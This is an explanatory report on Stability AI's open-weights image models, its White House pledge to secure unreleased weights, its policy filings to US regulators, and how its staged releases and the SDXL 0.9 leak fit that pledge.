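# Stability AI's open-weights releases and its White House promise to secure model weights

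## What did Stability AI promise about model weights?

Stability AI develops generative AI models, which produce images, sound, video or text on request. Its best-known product is Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download and run. In September 2023 the company signed the White House voluntary AI commitments, a list of eight promises about safety, security and public trust. The third was to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. Because the promise refers to unreleased weights, it is largely consistent with the company's practice of giving other weights away.

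Shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Stability AI described itself as a global company headquartered in London and led by its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque. It said it shared its models openly "with appropriate safeguards", and estimated that Stable Diffusion powered as much as 80% of AI-generated imagery. It also cited its signing of the White House commitments as evidence that it took the safety of open models seriously. The company has since moved towards the entertainment industry, and in August 2026 it described itself, now from Los Angeles, as a maker of AI products for professionals in music, gaming and entertainment (Stability AI, 2026). *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model* (Dina, 2026) reported a $76 million funding round that brought in the three record companies, the games publisher Electronic Arts and AMD Ventures.

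### Weights, open weights and hosted access

A generative model is a large network of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples until the network produces useful results, and the final values are the model's weights. Developers also call them parameters when counting them, so a model with 3.5 billion parameters has roughly 3.5 billion weights. Anyone with the weights, the code that does the arithmetic, and suitable hardware can run the model.

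A model has open weights if anyone may download them, usually under a licence. The term "open source" also concerns the licence terms, the code and the training data, but companies, including Stability, have often used the two terms interchangeably. The alternative to open weights is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the user sends requests through a website or a programming interface (API) and gets back only the output. The developer can then refuse a request, close an account, or change or withdraw the model.

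A company can release the same model as downloadable weights and through an API. Stability AI did both on the same day with SDXL 1.0, the image model it released in July 2023, according to its post *Announcing SDXL 1.0*. The company's current home page still lists a self-hosted licence and a platform API as separate options. So a paid API does not show that a model's weights are private.

Downloaded weights are ordinary files. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, SDXL's 3.5-billion-parameter base model takes up about seven gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Stability expected it to run on consumer graphics cards with eight gigabytes of memory. A copy works as well as the original and needs no contact with the developer. The developer can take down its download page, change the licence for later versions or sue someone who breaks the terms, but none of this deletes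 the copies on other people's machines. People with a copy can also fine-tune the model (train it further), which can add abilities or remove safeguards. The same is true of stolen weights. If a thief posts them online, the effect is that of an open release that the developer did not choose and cannot reverse.

### The four duties

Stability AI signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Under the third heading, companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, and the three sentences of detail that follow contain four duties.

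The general promise is to treat the unreleased weights of "models in scope" as core intellectual property, especially with regard to cybersecurity and insider threats. This standard of care requires a company to protect those weights as carefully as the things it would least like to lose, such as its source code or unannounced products.

The company must also limit access to people "whose job function requires it". That presumably includes engineers who train or serve the model, but not salespeople.

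Stability AI also promised to run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats. The White House did not define "insider threat", but it ordinarily means the risk that someone with legitimate access copies, leaks or alters the weights. Such a programme might log who opens the files and flag an unusually large transfer. The company should protect the weights as well as it protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". A firm that guards its trade secrets loosely could therefore meet this part of the promise while guarding its weights loosely too.

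The last duty is to keep and use the weights somewhere "appropriately secure", so that an "unsanctioned release" is less likely. This covers threats from outsiders as well as staff. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary on the first round of commitments for the research organisation GovAI, noted that senior US officials had warned of adversaries such as China trying to steal leading companies' models. Again, the commitment doesn't specify how to measure what counts as appropriate.

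For a company like Stability, the most important word in the commitment is "unsanctioned". A release is unsanctioned if the company has not authorised it, as when an employee leaks the files or an intruder takes them. The commitment does not stop the company from authorising a release itself, and it lists no dangerous capabilities that would rule one out. Once the company publishes weights on purpose, they are no longer unreleased, and the detailed duties cease to apply to them. (The heading also mentions "proprietary" weights, but the text beneath it refers only to unreleased ones.) The White House did not specify whether weights still count as unreleased after a release to a limited group of outside researchers, such as Stability had made with SDXL 0.9, the predecessor of SDXL 1.0.

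The fact sheet for the September signing goes slightly further. In it, the White House wrote that the companies agreed it was vital for weights to be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The same words appear in the fact sheet for the earlier round, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). "Only when intended" restates the ban on leaks, but "when security risks are considered" adds a condition on deliberate releases. The condition is weak, because a company can consider a risk and publish anyway. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the July announcement contained no details on how a company should decide whether to release weights intentionally. They found this unsurprising because the signatories disagreed. Meta had opened some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to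 do so.

### Which models the promise covered

Stability joined the White House commitments in the second round, with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Seven other companies had made the first-round commitments in July 2023. The wording on weight security was identical in both rounds, but the White House had changed the definition of which models the commitments covered.

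In July, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* applied the commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2 for language and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for image generation. The September version changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment" and dropped the examples. This was probably because several of the new signatories were not building models at the industry frontier, so the July definition would have required little of them. The September definition covered any model more powerful than the company's previous best, even if the company was far behind the leaders.

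The new definition is hard to apply to Stability's image models. When the company signed, its best image model was SDXL 1.0, which it called its flagship. By the following March, its researchers had built a set of successors called Stable Diffusion 3, including one with about 8 billion parameters and one with about 2 billion. It is hard to tell from the definition whether the weights of these two models were in scope before their release.

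If size is the measure, the promise covers the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 2-billion one, since SDXL has 3.5 billion parameters. But SDXL's size depends on which parts are counted. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that the network that generates the image has 2.6 billion parameters, and that the text encoders, which turn the user's request into numbers, have another 817 million. The optional second-stage refiner brings the whole pipeline to 6.6 billion. The Stable Diffusion 3 figures count only the image-generating network, so the smaller model's 2 billion should be compared with SDXL's 2.6 billion.

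Size is a poor proxy for ability, because a better design or better training data can make up for a smaller size. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compares the new models with SDXL on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes. Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the 8-billion-parameter model after further training on human preferences and at a higher resolution.

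| GenEval score | SDXL | SD3, 2 billion | SD3, 8 billion | SD3, 8 billion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

On the overall score the 2-billion model beats SDXL, and so did a still smaller one in the same study, with 0.58. That would put both Stable Diffusion 3 models in scope. Yet the 2-billion model is clearly worse than SDXL at rendering a requested colour, and so is the 8-billion model before tuning. Whether a model is "overall" more powerful then depends on how much weight one gives to colour as against counting, and the commitment provides no weighting. (These were research models, and the weights that Stability later published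 need not behave identically.)

The type of test can also change the result. When Podell and colleagues asked users to choose between images from SDXL and two older Stable Diffusion models, users picked one of the two SDXL versions (with or without the refiner) about 85% of the time. This improvement did not show up in two standard automatic measures. FID compares generated images statistically with real ones, and the CLIP score rates how well an image fits its caption. A company that relied on those measures could have concluded that SDXL was no better than its predecessors.

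These doubts hardly matter for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is larger than SDXL and, once tuned, better in every category. The 2-billion-parameter model is the borderline case. In *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI introduced it as the company's most sophisticated image generator to date, which supports including it. But that description is advertising rather than a measurement, and The Decoder (2024) reported that the model was much smaller than the full 8-billion version.

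Whether the models are in scope also depends on when the comparison is made. If "current" refers to the day of signing, the models are compared with SDXL, and both are probably in scope. If it refers to the company's best model at any given time, the 8-billion model replaces SDXL as soon as it exists, and the 2-billion model falls out of scope because the 8-billion model is stronger. On this second reading, the word "produced" favours excluding the 2-billion model, since a model can be produced long before anyone outside the company receives it. In July, by contrast, the White House had explained the frontier in terms of "currently released models". If that test also changed over time, the 2-billion model would still have fallen short, because by early 2024 OpenAI had released DALL-E 3, which scored 0.67 overall in the comparison by Esser and colleagues.

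All of this assumes that image models should be compared with image models. The September definition refers only to the company's most advanced model, and Stability made many kinds. In a statement to the US Senate in late 2023, Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, listed language models, software-development models, an audio model and video models. Arguably, the most advanced of them was a language model. *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (Stability AI, 2023) reported that Stable Beluga 2 ranked first on a public leaderboard of open language models that July. There is no common scale for comparing language models with image models. Parameter count, which is 70 billion for Stable Beluga 2, does not provide one.

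It is also debatable whether Stability AI "produced" Stable Beluga 2. Stability AI's *Stable Beluga 2*, the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes it as a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, whose weights came from Meta. The language models that Stability AI had trained itself, called Stable LM, started at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The July text had at least named a separate benchmark for images, but with the examples gone, each signatory had to settle such questions for itself.

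Outside assessors have also had to judge which models to consider. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each signatory on its flagship model, which they picked partly from the company's public descriptions. For Stability they chose Stable Diffusion 3.5, a later image model. The choice is sensible, but it does not show which models Stability considered in scope. Stability is not known to have publicly interpreted the clause, so any account of how it read the promise is an inference from its policy papers and conduct.

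### A voluntary promise

The commitments had no legal force of their own. The law firm Jones Day described the July round as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), and the September round was also voluntary. Wang and colleagues stress that such measures carry no penalty for non-compliance, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Signatories agreed to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models, but not on how they protected their weights. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company was keeping its weight-security promise. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public description of the defences would help an attacker.

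The September text also gave signatories more flexibility than the July one. It added a sentence in which the companies recognised that AI developers have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and that risk management should depend on what each system can do. This supports lighter requirements for a maker of image models than for a company whose systems might help with cyberattacks, but it does not remove any of the four duties.

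The White House presented the promises as temporary. It called the July commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the September ones a bridge to government action. Under both texts, companies intended to keep their promises until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Neither text set a date or specified which country's regulations would count. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the government did not undo the companies' commitments when it rescinded the order.

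## Why did Stability AI publish weights, and what did it say about securing them?

Stability AI explained its practice of publishing weights in three papers for US policymakers. The first, Stability AI (2023), is a letter signed by Emad Mostaque and sent in May 2023 to the leaders of a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Brooks's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* followed late that year. The fullest is Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which the company sent in March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying open weights under President Biden's executive order. Because all three are lobbying documents, they are good evidence of what the company was willing to argue in public, but weaker evidence of why it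 made any particular decision.

### The case for publishing

On safety, Stability argued that AI models would soon underpin schools, hospitals and search engines, so people other than the developer should be able to check them. Researchers and regulators who have the weights can test a model directly, look for vulnerabilities and try out fixes, whereas with a closed model they have to trust the developer for much of this. The argument depends on outsiders doing the checking and on the weights giving them enough information to do it. Brooks conceded that transparency was "not a complete answer", because nobody can yet reliably explain how a model arrives at a particular output. He expected standardised tests to fill much of the gap.

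No one can tell from the weights alone which images went into training. In its 2023 letter, Stability AI had called for open datasets as well as open models, so that outsiders could look for bias and errors in the data. A discovery soon strengthened the case for open datasets. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had examined a dataset that developers used to train systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had found more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in it.

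By March 2024 Stability was saying only that researchers could identify bias and omissions "if given access to the underlying datasets". In *Stable Diffusion*, the European Open Source AI Index assessed version 3.5 Large, a model from October 2024. It found that the weights were available, but the account of the training data was unclear and there was no training code. The closest thing to a reply in the papers is Stability AI's definition of "open", which covered any model with publicly available parameters. The company also told NTIA that there were "gradients" of release. This is a fair use of the word "open", but it weakens the safety argument, because outsiders can test what such a model does but will struggle to trace a fault to its source.

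The competition argument starts from cost. OpenAI had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, and Stability estimated that a new language model with 70 billion parameters would need nearly $5 million of rented computing. Anyone who downloads finished weights avoids that bill and can spend their money on adapting the model. Without open weights, the company argued, a few firms would control AI, much as a few firms control online search and social media. To show that people do build on open models, Stability AI counted the variants that outside developers had published on Hugging Face by February 2024. In round numbers:

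| Model family | Outside developers | Variants | Downloads of variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 11,600 | 44,400 | 238 million |
| Llama (Meta) | 4,600 | 12,100 | 11.6 million |
| SDXL (Stability AI) | 1,400 | 2,000 | 0.9 million |
| Stable LM (Stability AI) | 130 | 260 | 0.02 million |

These numbers are good evidence of reuse, at least for SDXL, but they don't show how many variants became products that compete with the large firms.

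Openness also served Stability's own interests. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, made this point alongside Brooks at a House of Lords hearing on 12 September 2023 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said open source is an old business strategy in which a company gives away one layer of its technology to undercut rivals and earns its money from another. He gave Google's Android as an example and said Meta and Stability also had business objectives in releasing their models. Brooks agreed with much of what Hogarth said and replied that open and closed models would exist side by side.

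Stability acknowledged its commercial interests to the senators, saying that its paid work adapting models for other organisations helped to fund its open research. Hogarth's point suggests that the policy could change with the business, though the case for openness can still be sound if the company profits from it. Even in March 2024, Stability had not opened everything, and said only that it intended to release open versions of its audio models "in due course".

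Stability also argued that open weights let users correct a model's faults. It compared a newly trained model to a raw engine, and said the model is prone to bias and misinformation until someone adjusts it for a particular job. People who know the job can do this by fine-tuning, for a small fraction of the original training cost. Brooks told the Lords that Stability's team had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days, and that people had downloaded the fine-tuned model about 300,000 times in a month.

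The last argument was about control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can fine-tune it on patient records without sending them to a supplier, and the supplier cannot raise the price, withdraw the model or change it without notice. This is probably the least disputed of the four arguments. NTIA's report on the inquiry, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), lists data protection among the benefits of open weights, but also notes that a developer who cannot see the data is less likely to notice misuse.

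### Four layers of defence

Stability AI accepted that open models posed "unique challenges" for preventing misuse. It said there was no "silver bullet", but that four layers of defence together made misuse harder.

The first layer is the model. Before release, the developer can filter unsafe material out of the training data, fine-tune the model to behave better and publish its known limitations. Stability also attached licences that banned unlawful and misleading uses. The second is the deployer, who runs the model for others. A deployer can block unsafe requests and outputs, as Stability said it did on its own hosted services, and can add invisible watermarks to images. The third is the user, who must obey laws on fraud, defamation, hacking and intimate images whatever tool they use. The fourth is the platform, such as a social network, which can use watermarks and other signals to limit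 the spread of harmful content.

But someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home is both deployer and user, so they can leave out the filters and the watermark. They can also undo much of the first layer, since fine-tuning removes safeguards as well as faults. NTIA noted that people also get around closed models' safeguards, for example by wording requests cleverly, but that a company serving a model through an API has countermeasures that don't reliably work on downloaded weights. Data filtering is harder to undo than a learned refusal, because the abuser has to put back what the developer left out. But according to NTIA, making abusive images with an open model takes only a set of images to fine-tune it on. Stability's scheme therefore relies mainly on the law and the platforms against a determined abuser, and platforms can act only after the image has been made.

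Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, described people using open-source image models to produce child sexual abuse material. NTIA found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version, could produce such material directly, and that apps were using fine-tuned versions of the model. In a case study from November 2024, two years after the model's release, Thorn (2024) wrote that abuse material "was, and still is" being made with it. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a summary of the case study, calls on hosting sites to remove models. Removal would make new copies harder to find but, as Brooks had conceded to the Lords, it would not recall the copies already in use.

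Stability said that it had not released these versions. In a footnote to the NTIA comments, it attributed version 1.0 to a research team at LMU Munich and version 1.5 to Runway, another AI company. It said that it took over exclusive development in late 2022, starting with version 2.0, and it had told the senators that it filtered the training data for the versions it developed alone. Who released the early versions matters because the best-documented misuse involves a model that Stability says another company published. But Stability had written in the 2023 letter that it "collaborated with research partners to release" Stable Diffusion in 2022. Its estimate that Stable Diffusion models were behind up to 80% of AI-generated images presumably counted the early versions too.

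Stability later took part in work against child sexual abuse. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of principles and recommended measures, lists it among seven participating companies.

### Marginal risk and the NTIA inquiry

In its NTIA comments, Stability argued mainly against licensing, which would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Much of its case rested on marginal risk, the harm a released model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. For example, if a language model can summarise dangerous biology but a search engine finds the same material just as easily, the model's marginal risk is small.

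Stability AI proposed that policymakers work in four steps. They would first estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse from what a model can realistically do, then subtract the effect of technical and legal safeguards to find the residual risk. Next, they would decide whether the residual risk justifies intervention. They could consider marginal risk in making that decision. Finally, they would account for how a restriction would reduce transparency, competition and security.

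The company argued that the case for licensing failed by this standard. The executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act set extra duties at 10²⁵. Stability feared that such thresholds would lead to a licensing scheme, and objected that they measured a model's size, not its danger. It saw little evidence that open models made chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to obtain than search engines already did. Governments did not license Photoshop or Word, though people had used both to make fakes and scams. US export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, and Stability pointed out that American courts had treated some limits on publishing software as a free-speech question. It also thought that independent developers could not meet a licence's conditions.

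The marginal-risk test has a timing problem. As NTIA pointed out, most research examines models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after their release, when nobody can recall them. Each release also adds to the tools that later models are compared with, so the next model of similar strength will appear to add little risk. NTIA itself used the test, but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

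Stability estimated that open language models once took about 28 months to approach a leading closed model, but that the gap had since fallen to between eight and ten months. It put the gap for image models at about four months. Stability wanted regulators to assume that open equivalents would keep following quickly. If so, regulators have less time to study a new ability in a closed model before anyone can download an open model that has it.

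Brooks had offered a partial answer at the Lords hearing. He expected developers of the largest models to evaluate them robustly before they could "perhaps release or expose that model publicly". That sounds close to the pre-release controls that Stability opposed six months later. The two positions are consistent only if developers must test their models but don't need government approval to release them, and Brooks didn't say who would make the final decision on release.

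NTIA published its conclusions in July 2024, after receiving 332 comments. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government leave them unrestricted for now, monitor the risks and keep the power to act. It largely agreed with Stability about CBRN weapons, finding that no model then available, open or closed, helped more than information already on the internet, but it warned that later models might differ.

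NTIA disagreed with Stability's overall argument on abusive imagery. It concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk of both child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images by making them quick and cheap to produce in bulk. The inquiry formally covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and no open image model was then that large. Stability got the outcome it wanted on restrictions, but NTIA's clearest finding of added harm concerned image models, the kind for which the company was best known.

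### What Stability said about security

Stability AI wrote much less about keeping weights secure. In its May 2023 letter, four months before it signed the White House commitments, it accepted that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards". It suggested that authorities consider "operational security and information security guidelines" for developers of highly capable, highly adaptable models that met set criteria for serious risk. It also said that state and non-state actors might misuse larger models or turn them into weapons. Stability described its own work as practical AI for everyday tasks, "not a quest for godlike intelligence". It didn't suggest that the proposed guidelines should apply to its own models, and nobody had yet defined the class of models they would cover.

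Stability AI came closest to discussing theft in paragraph 36 of its NTIA comments, on how the law should define open models. It argued that the line between open and closed models often didn't matter, since keeping the weights of a bank's chatbot private doesn't make the chatbot more reliable. For CBRN risks, it said, the line might not help much because "a single instance of theft or misuse could pose an unacceptable risk". Rules might therefore target "any weights that are not otherwise subject to heightened security controls", including those of closed models that a company used only internally. In the next paragraph, Stability AI added that weights can spread further than their developer intends, and cited a language model whose weights had leaked beyond the researchers meant to have them.

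Stability did not spell it out, but this argument also rules out publishing the weights of any model capable of such harm. Published weights have no security controls, and a public download gives far more people access than the single theft the argument treats as unacceptable. Stability could defend both this rule and open release only as long as no open model was that dangerous, which is roughly what it believed about the models of the time.

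Neither paragraph mentions the White House commitments. Stability cited them elsewhere in the comments as a sign of its good faith, alongside its work with Thorn and a British statement on child sexual abuse. Brooks also cited them this way in his Senate statement, as did the company when it announced that it was joining a US government consortium on AI safety. At the Lords hearing, a few hours before the White House announced the new signatories, Brooks gave fine-tuning models before release and tagging AI-generated content as examples of what the company was promising, but didn't mention weights.

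Stability also did not explain in the three papers who could access its unreleased weights, how it stored them or whether it had a programme against insider threats. This omission is weak evidence of its actual practice, since NTIA had asked about published weights, not unreleased ones.

Stability's papers best support the inference that it thought a model's security should depend on how dangerous the model was, and that developers should decide whether to publish. The 2023 letter and paragraph 36 support the first point. The company's opposition to licensing and Brooks's view that existing AI should remain "a presumptively open technology" support the second. Stability also told the senators that organisations could build on open models while keeping control of their own "unique model parameters", so it evidently did not object to owners keeping their weights private.

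The weakest step in this inference is the one from Stability's views on policy to what it promised the White House. In paragraph 36 Stability was discussing a possible regulation on weapons risks, whereas the White House commitment applied to any unreleased model more powerful than the company's previous best, dangerous or not. Stability may well have thought that only dangerous models needed heightened security. But if an unreleased image model was in scope, Stability had promised by signing to guard it as closely as its trade secrets.

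## How did Stability AI stage its releases, and did unreleased weights stay private?

Stability's promise to secure a model's weights applied only until it published them. For the larger image models, the period between building a model and releasing it to the public lasted weeks or months, and the company usually widened access in steps.

### What each stage allows

Stability AI usually offered hosted access to a model before releasing its weights. Hosting lets a developer charge for use, see what people ask for, get feedback quickly and withdraw the model if it chooses. The company began a hosted test of SDXL on 13 April 2023, and by late June nearly 7,000 people on the chat service Discord had made over 700,000 images with it.

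In a gated research release, the developer gives the weights to approved applicants under a research-only licence. These researchers can examine and fine-tune the model directly, which people using it through a hosted service can't do. The developer can end a researcher's right to use the weights, but has to trust the researcher to delete the files.

When a developer offers a model as a public download, it no longer chooses who receives it. The European Open Source AI Index notes that people downloading Stable Diffusion 3.5 must give contact details and accept a licence, but this is closer to registration than approval. After publishing the weights, the developer can still charge businesses for a licence, but it can no longer withdraw the model.

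These were the main releases:

| Date | Model | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Weights for researchers, then for the public |
| October 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Public weights, from Runway |
| April 2023 | SDXL beta | Hosted access |
| June 2023 | SDXL 0.9 | Hosted access, and weights for approved researchers |
| 26 July 2023 | SDXL 1.0 | Public weights and hosted access |
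| 22 February 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Waiting list for a preview |
| 17 April 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3 Turbo | Hosted access through the API |
| 12 June 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Public weights (Large and Ultra stayed hosted) |
| 22 October 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Large Turbo | Public weights |
| 29 October 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Public weights |
| 2026 | Stable Audio 3.0 | Public weights for three of four models |

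### Before the promise

Stability also released its first image model in stages, but quickly. In its August 2022 *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company offered researchers the weights as a "first stage". More than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day with the model, and the company said their output was helping it prepare for a public release. It released the model to the public later that month.

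In October 2022 Runway, one of the organisations behind the model, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, Hugging Face's julien-c wrote that Stability had asked the site to take the model down, "characterizing it as a leak of their IP". Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He said version 1.5 continued research by Runway and LMU Munich, and he thanked Stability for donating the computing power to retrain the model. Stability then withdrew its request.

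Stability had tried to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property almost a year before it promised the White House it would. The attempt failed because several organisations had built the model and they disagreed about who could publish it. The White House commitment doesn't address this problem, because a ban on "unsanctioned release" assumes that one company has the right to sanction it. By 2024, Stability was no longer calling the release a leak, and it attributed version 1.5 to Runway in its comments to NTIA.

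### SDXL 0.9

Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9 in June 2023. People could use it immediately on Clipdrop, the company's image-editing site, and the API was due to follow on 26 June. Researchers could apply for the weights through Hugging Face with an academic email address. Stability AI said this research-only access would last for "a limited period to collect feedback" and planned an open release for mid-July.

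Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* granted a personal licence for non-commercial research only. Researchers couldn't distribute, publish or host the weights without written consent. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Stability could also end it at any time by giving notice. The agreement gave Stability a legal claim against someone who leaked the weights, but it did little to prevent a leak because it didn't require researchers to store the files securely or limit who could use the computer that held them.

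In early July the weights began to circulate by torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers, so there was no central copy to take down. A copy on Hugging Face was removed, but the torrent remained. There is no reliable public account of who leaked the weights. The licence was of little use by then, since people who got the files by torrent had never agreed to it.

The leak probably did little practical harm. Stability had always meant to publish the model, and it openly released the finished version on 26 July, about three weeks later (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But if testing in those weeks had found a serious fault, Stability could no longer have kept version 0.9 from the public, even if it fixed the fault in version 1.0.

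The leak did not break the White House promise, which Stability did not sign until that September. But it is relevant to whether weights in a gated release count as "unreleased", which the White House left open. Stability called SDXL 0.9 a "limited, research-only release", which suggests that such weights count as released. On that reading, however, a company could escape the security duties by giving the weights to a few approved outsiders. The licence suggests that the weights were still unreleased, because it treated the files as something to keep from the public. The purpose of the commitment also supports this reading, since a leak from a researcher's computer has the same effect as one from the developer's.

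The better reading is therefore that gated weights are still unreleased. On that reading, a gated release is hard to reconcile with the other duties. Stability would have to argue that outside researchers are people "whose job function requires" access, and it would need a way to detect an insider threat among people it doesn't employ. Repeating the SDXL 0.9 scheme on the same terms after September 2023 would have been difficult to defend.

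### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI announced its next major image model, Stable Diffusion 3, on 22 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* (2024). At first, people could only join a waiting list for the preview. The company said in its announcement, *Stable Diffusion 3*, that the preview would help it improve the model's "performance and safety ahead of an open release".

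Stability AI made the model available through its API on 17 April, together with a faster version called Turbo. In *Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available*, the company promised the weights "soon" to holders of a Stability AI Membership, and SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that it gave no timeline. Stability had announced the membership, a new source of revenue, the previous December, according to VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3 API now available as Stable Assist effort looms*.

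This time neither announcement offered weights to approved researchers, which removed the route by which SDXL 0.9 may have leaked. People outside Stability may still have had the files, however. The company delivered the API with a partner, Fireworks AI, which probably ran the model on its own servers. That would give Fireworks a good reason to hold the weights, so the arrangement fits the promise, but Stability would have been relying on Fireworks's security as well as its own.

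On 12 June Stability published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the 2-billion-parameter version. Two stronger versions, Large and Ultra, stayed on Stability's chatbot and Discord services. The Medium weights came with two licences. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) reported that non-commercial research was free, while small companies paid from $20 a month. Companies qualified for that price if they had less than $1 million each in revenue and investment, and fewer than a million monthly users.

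The release went badly. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* described users posting pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. Some users blamed Stability for filtering sexual images out of the training data, a step the company had reported in its March research paper. Justin Maier, head of the model-sharing site Civitai, agreed and accused the company of protecting itself from liability. 404 Media couldn't confirm the cause.

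The licence caused a separate dispute. On 17 June Civitai temporarily banned all Stable Diffusion 3 models, along with any model trained on their images. Maier feared the licence gave Stability too much power over models other people had built from its own. The company was short of money, and a future owner of the rights might demand fees or force creators to take their models down. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, thought people who fine-tuned the model would not own the result. He and Maier then helped start a group to build models with more permissive licences.

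In July, Stability AI's *License Update* made the model free for commercial use by anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million. The company also said it would never ask users who followed the licence and the law to delete their images or fine-tuned models. It could make these concessions because it still owned the rights.

Stability admitted that Medium had disappointed users and called it "still a work in progress". In the company's own tests, the model had performed much better than SDXL in most cases, but users soon noticed serious faults, mainly with body poses and words that were rare in the training data. The months of hosted access may have done little to catch these faults, because users seem to have been testing a different model. According to The Decoder, the version Stability had announced in April was the full one, with 8 billion parameters. Stability added Medium to the API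 only when people could also download it.

Stability had hoped to publish an improved version within weeks, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 did not launch until 22 October, according to SiliconANGLE. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* described the 8.1-billion-parameter Large as the most powerful model in the family, and the company made it available for download immediately under the revised licence. Large was a new model, about the same size as the hosted Stable Diffusion 3 Large but with design changes, so its release did not make the earlier model's weights public.

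### Why Stability held weights back

Stability said it waited to publish Stable Diffusion 3 because it wanted to make the model safer and because the model was not finished. Commentators suspected that the company also needed the money from hosted access.

The evidence best supports the explanation that the work was unfinished. Stability said in April that it was still improving the model before the open release, and in July it admitted that even the published version was incomplete. The admission is credible because a company has little to gain from making it, and users had found the faults themselves. Stability then chose to spend several months on a new version rather than release what it called a "quick fix".

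There is less evidence that safety testing decided the timing. In its announcements of February, April, June and October, Stability used nearly the same sentence about taking "reasonable steps" to prevent misuse. The June announcement added that the company had done extensive internal and external testing, but gave no results. Christian Laforte, then interim co-chief executive, told VentureBeat that the company was refining its safeguards in response to user feedback, which is a plausible use of a hosted period. But Stability has not publicly described a safety test that delayed a release or changed which model it published. The best-documented safeguard, filtering the training data, happens before training and doesn't require a staged release.

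Financial pressure could explain why Stability kept Large and Ultra hosted. When Medium came out, The Decoder wrote that Stability was "probably" holding back its strongest model because it needed to make money, and that it was reportedly running out of cash. This was the outlet's inference, but the circumstances support it. Mostaque had stepped down in March, and that same year the company received an $80 million rescue after overspending had brought it close to collapse, according to 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026). Stability published a model of the larger size only after the rescue, perhaps because the pressure had eased or because the model was ready.

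The same year, Stability made a more specific promise about staging in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, a pledge it made with Thorn and other companies. It committed to use "phased deployment when risks are unknown" and to monitor for abuse before launching a model broadly. For open weights, Stability would have to offer hosted access first, because it can't monitor people who run the model on their own hardware. Under the pledge, Stability itself judges when the risks are unknown.

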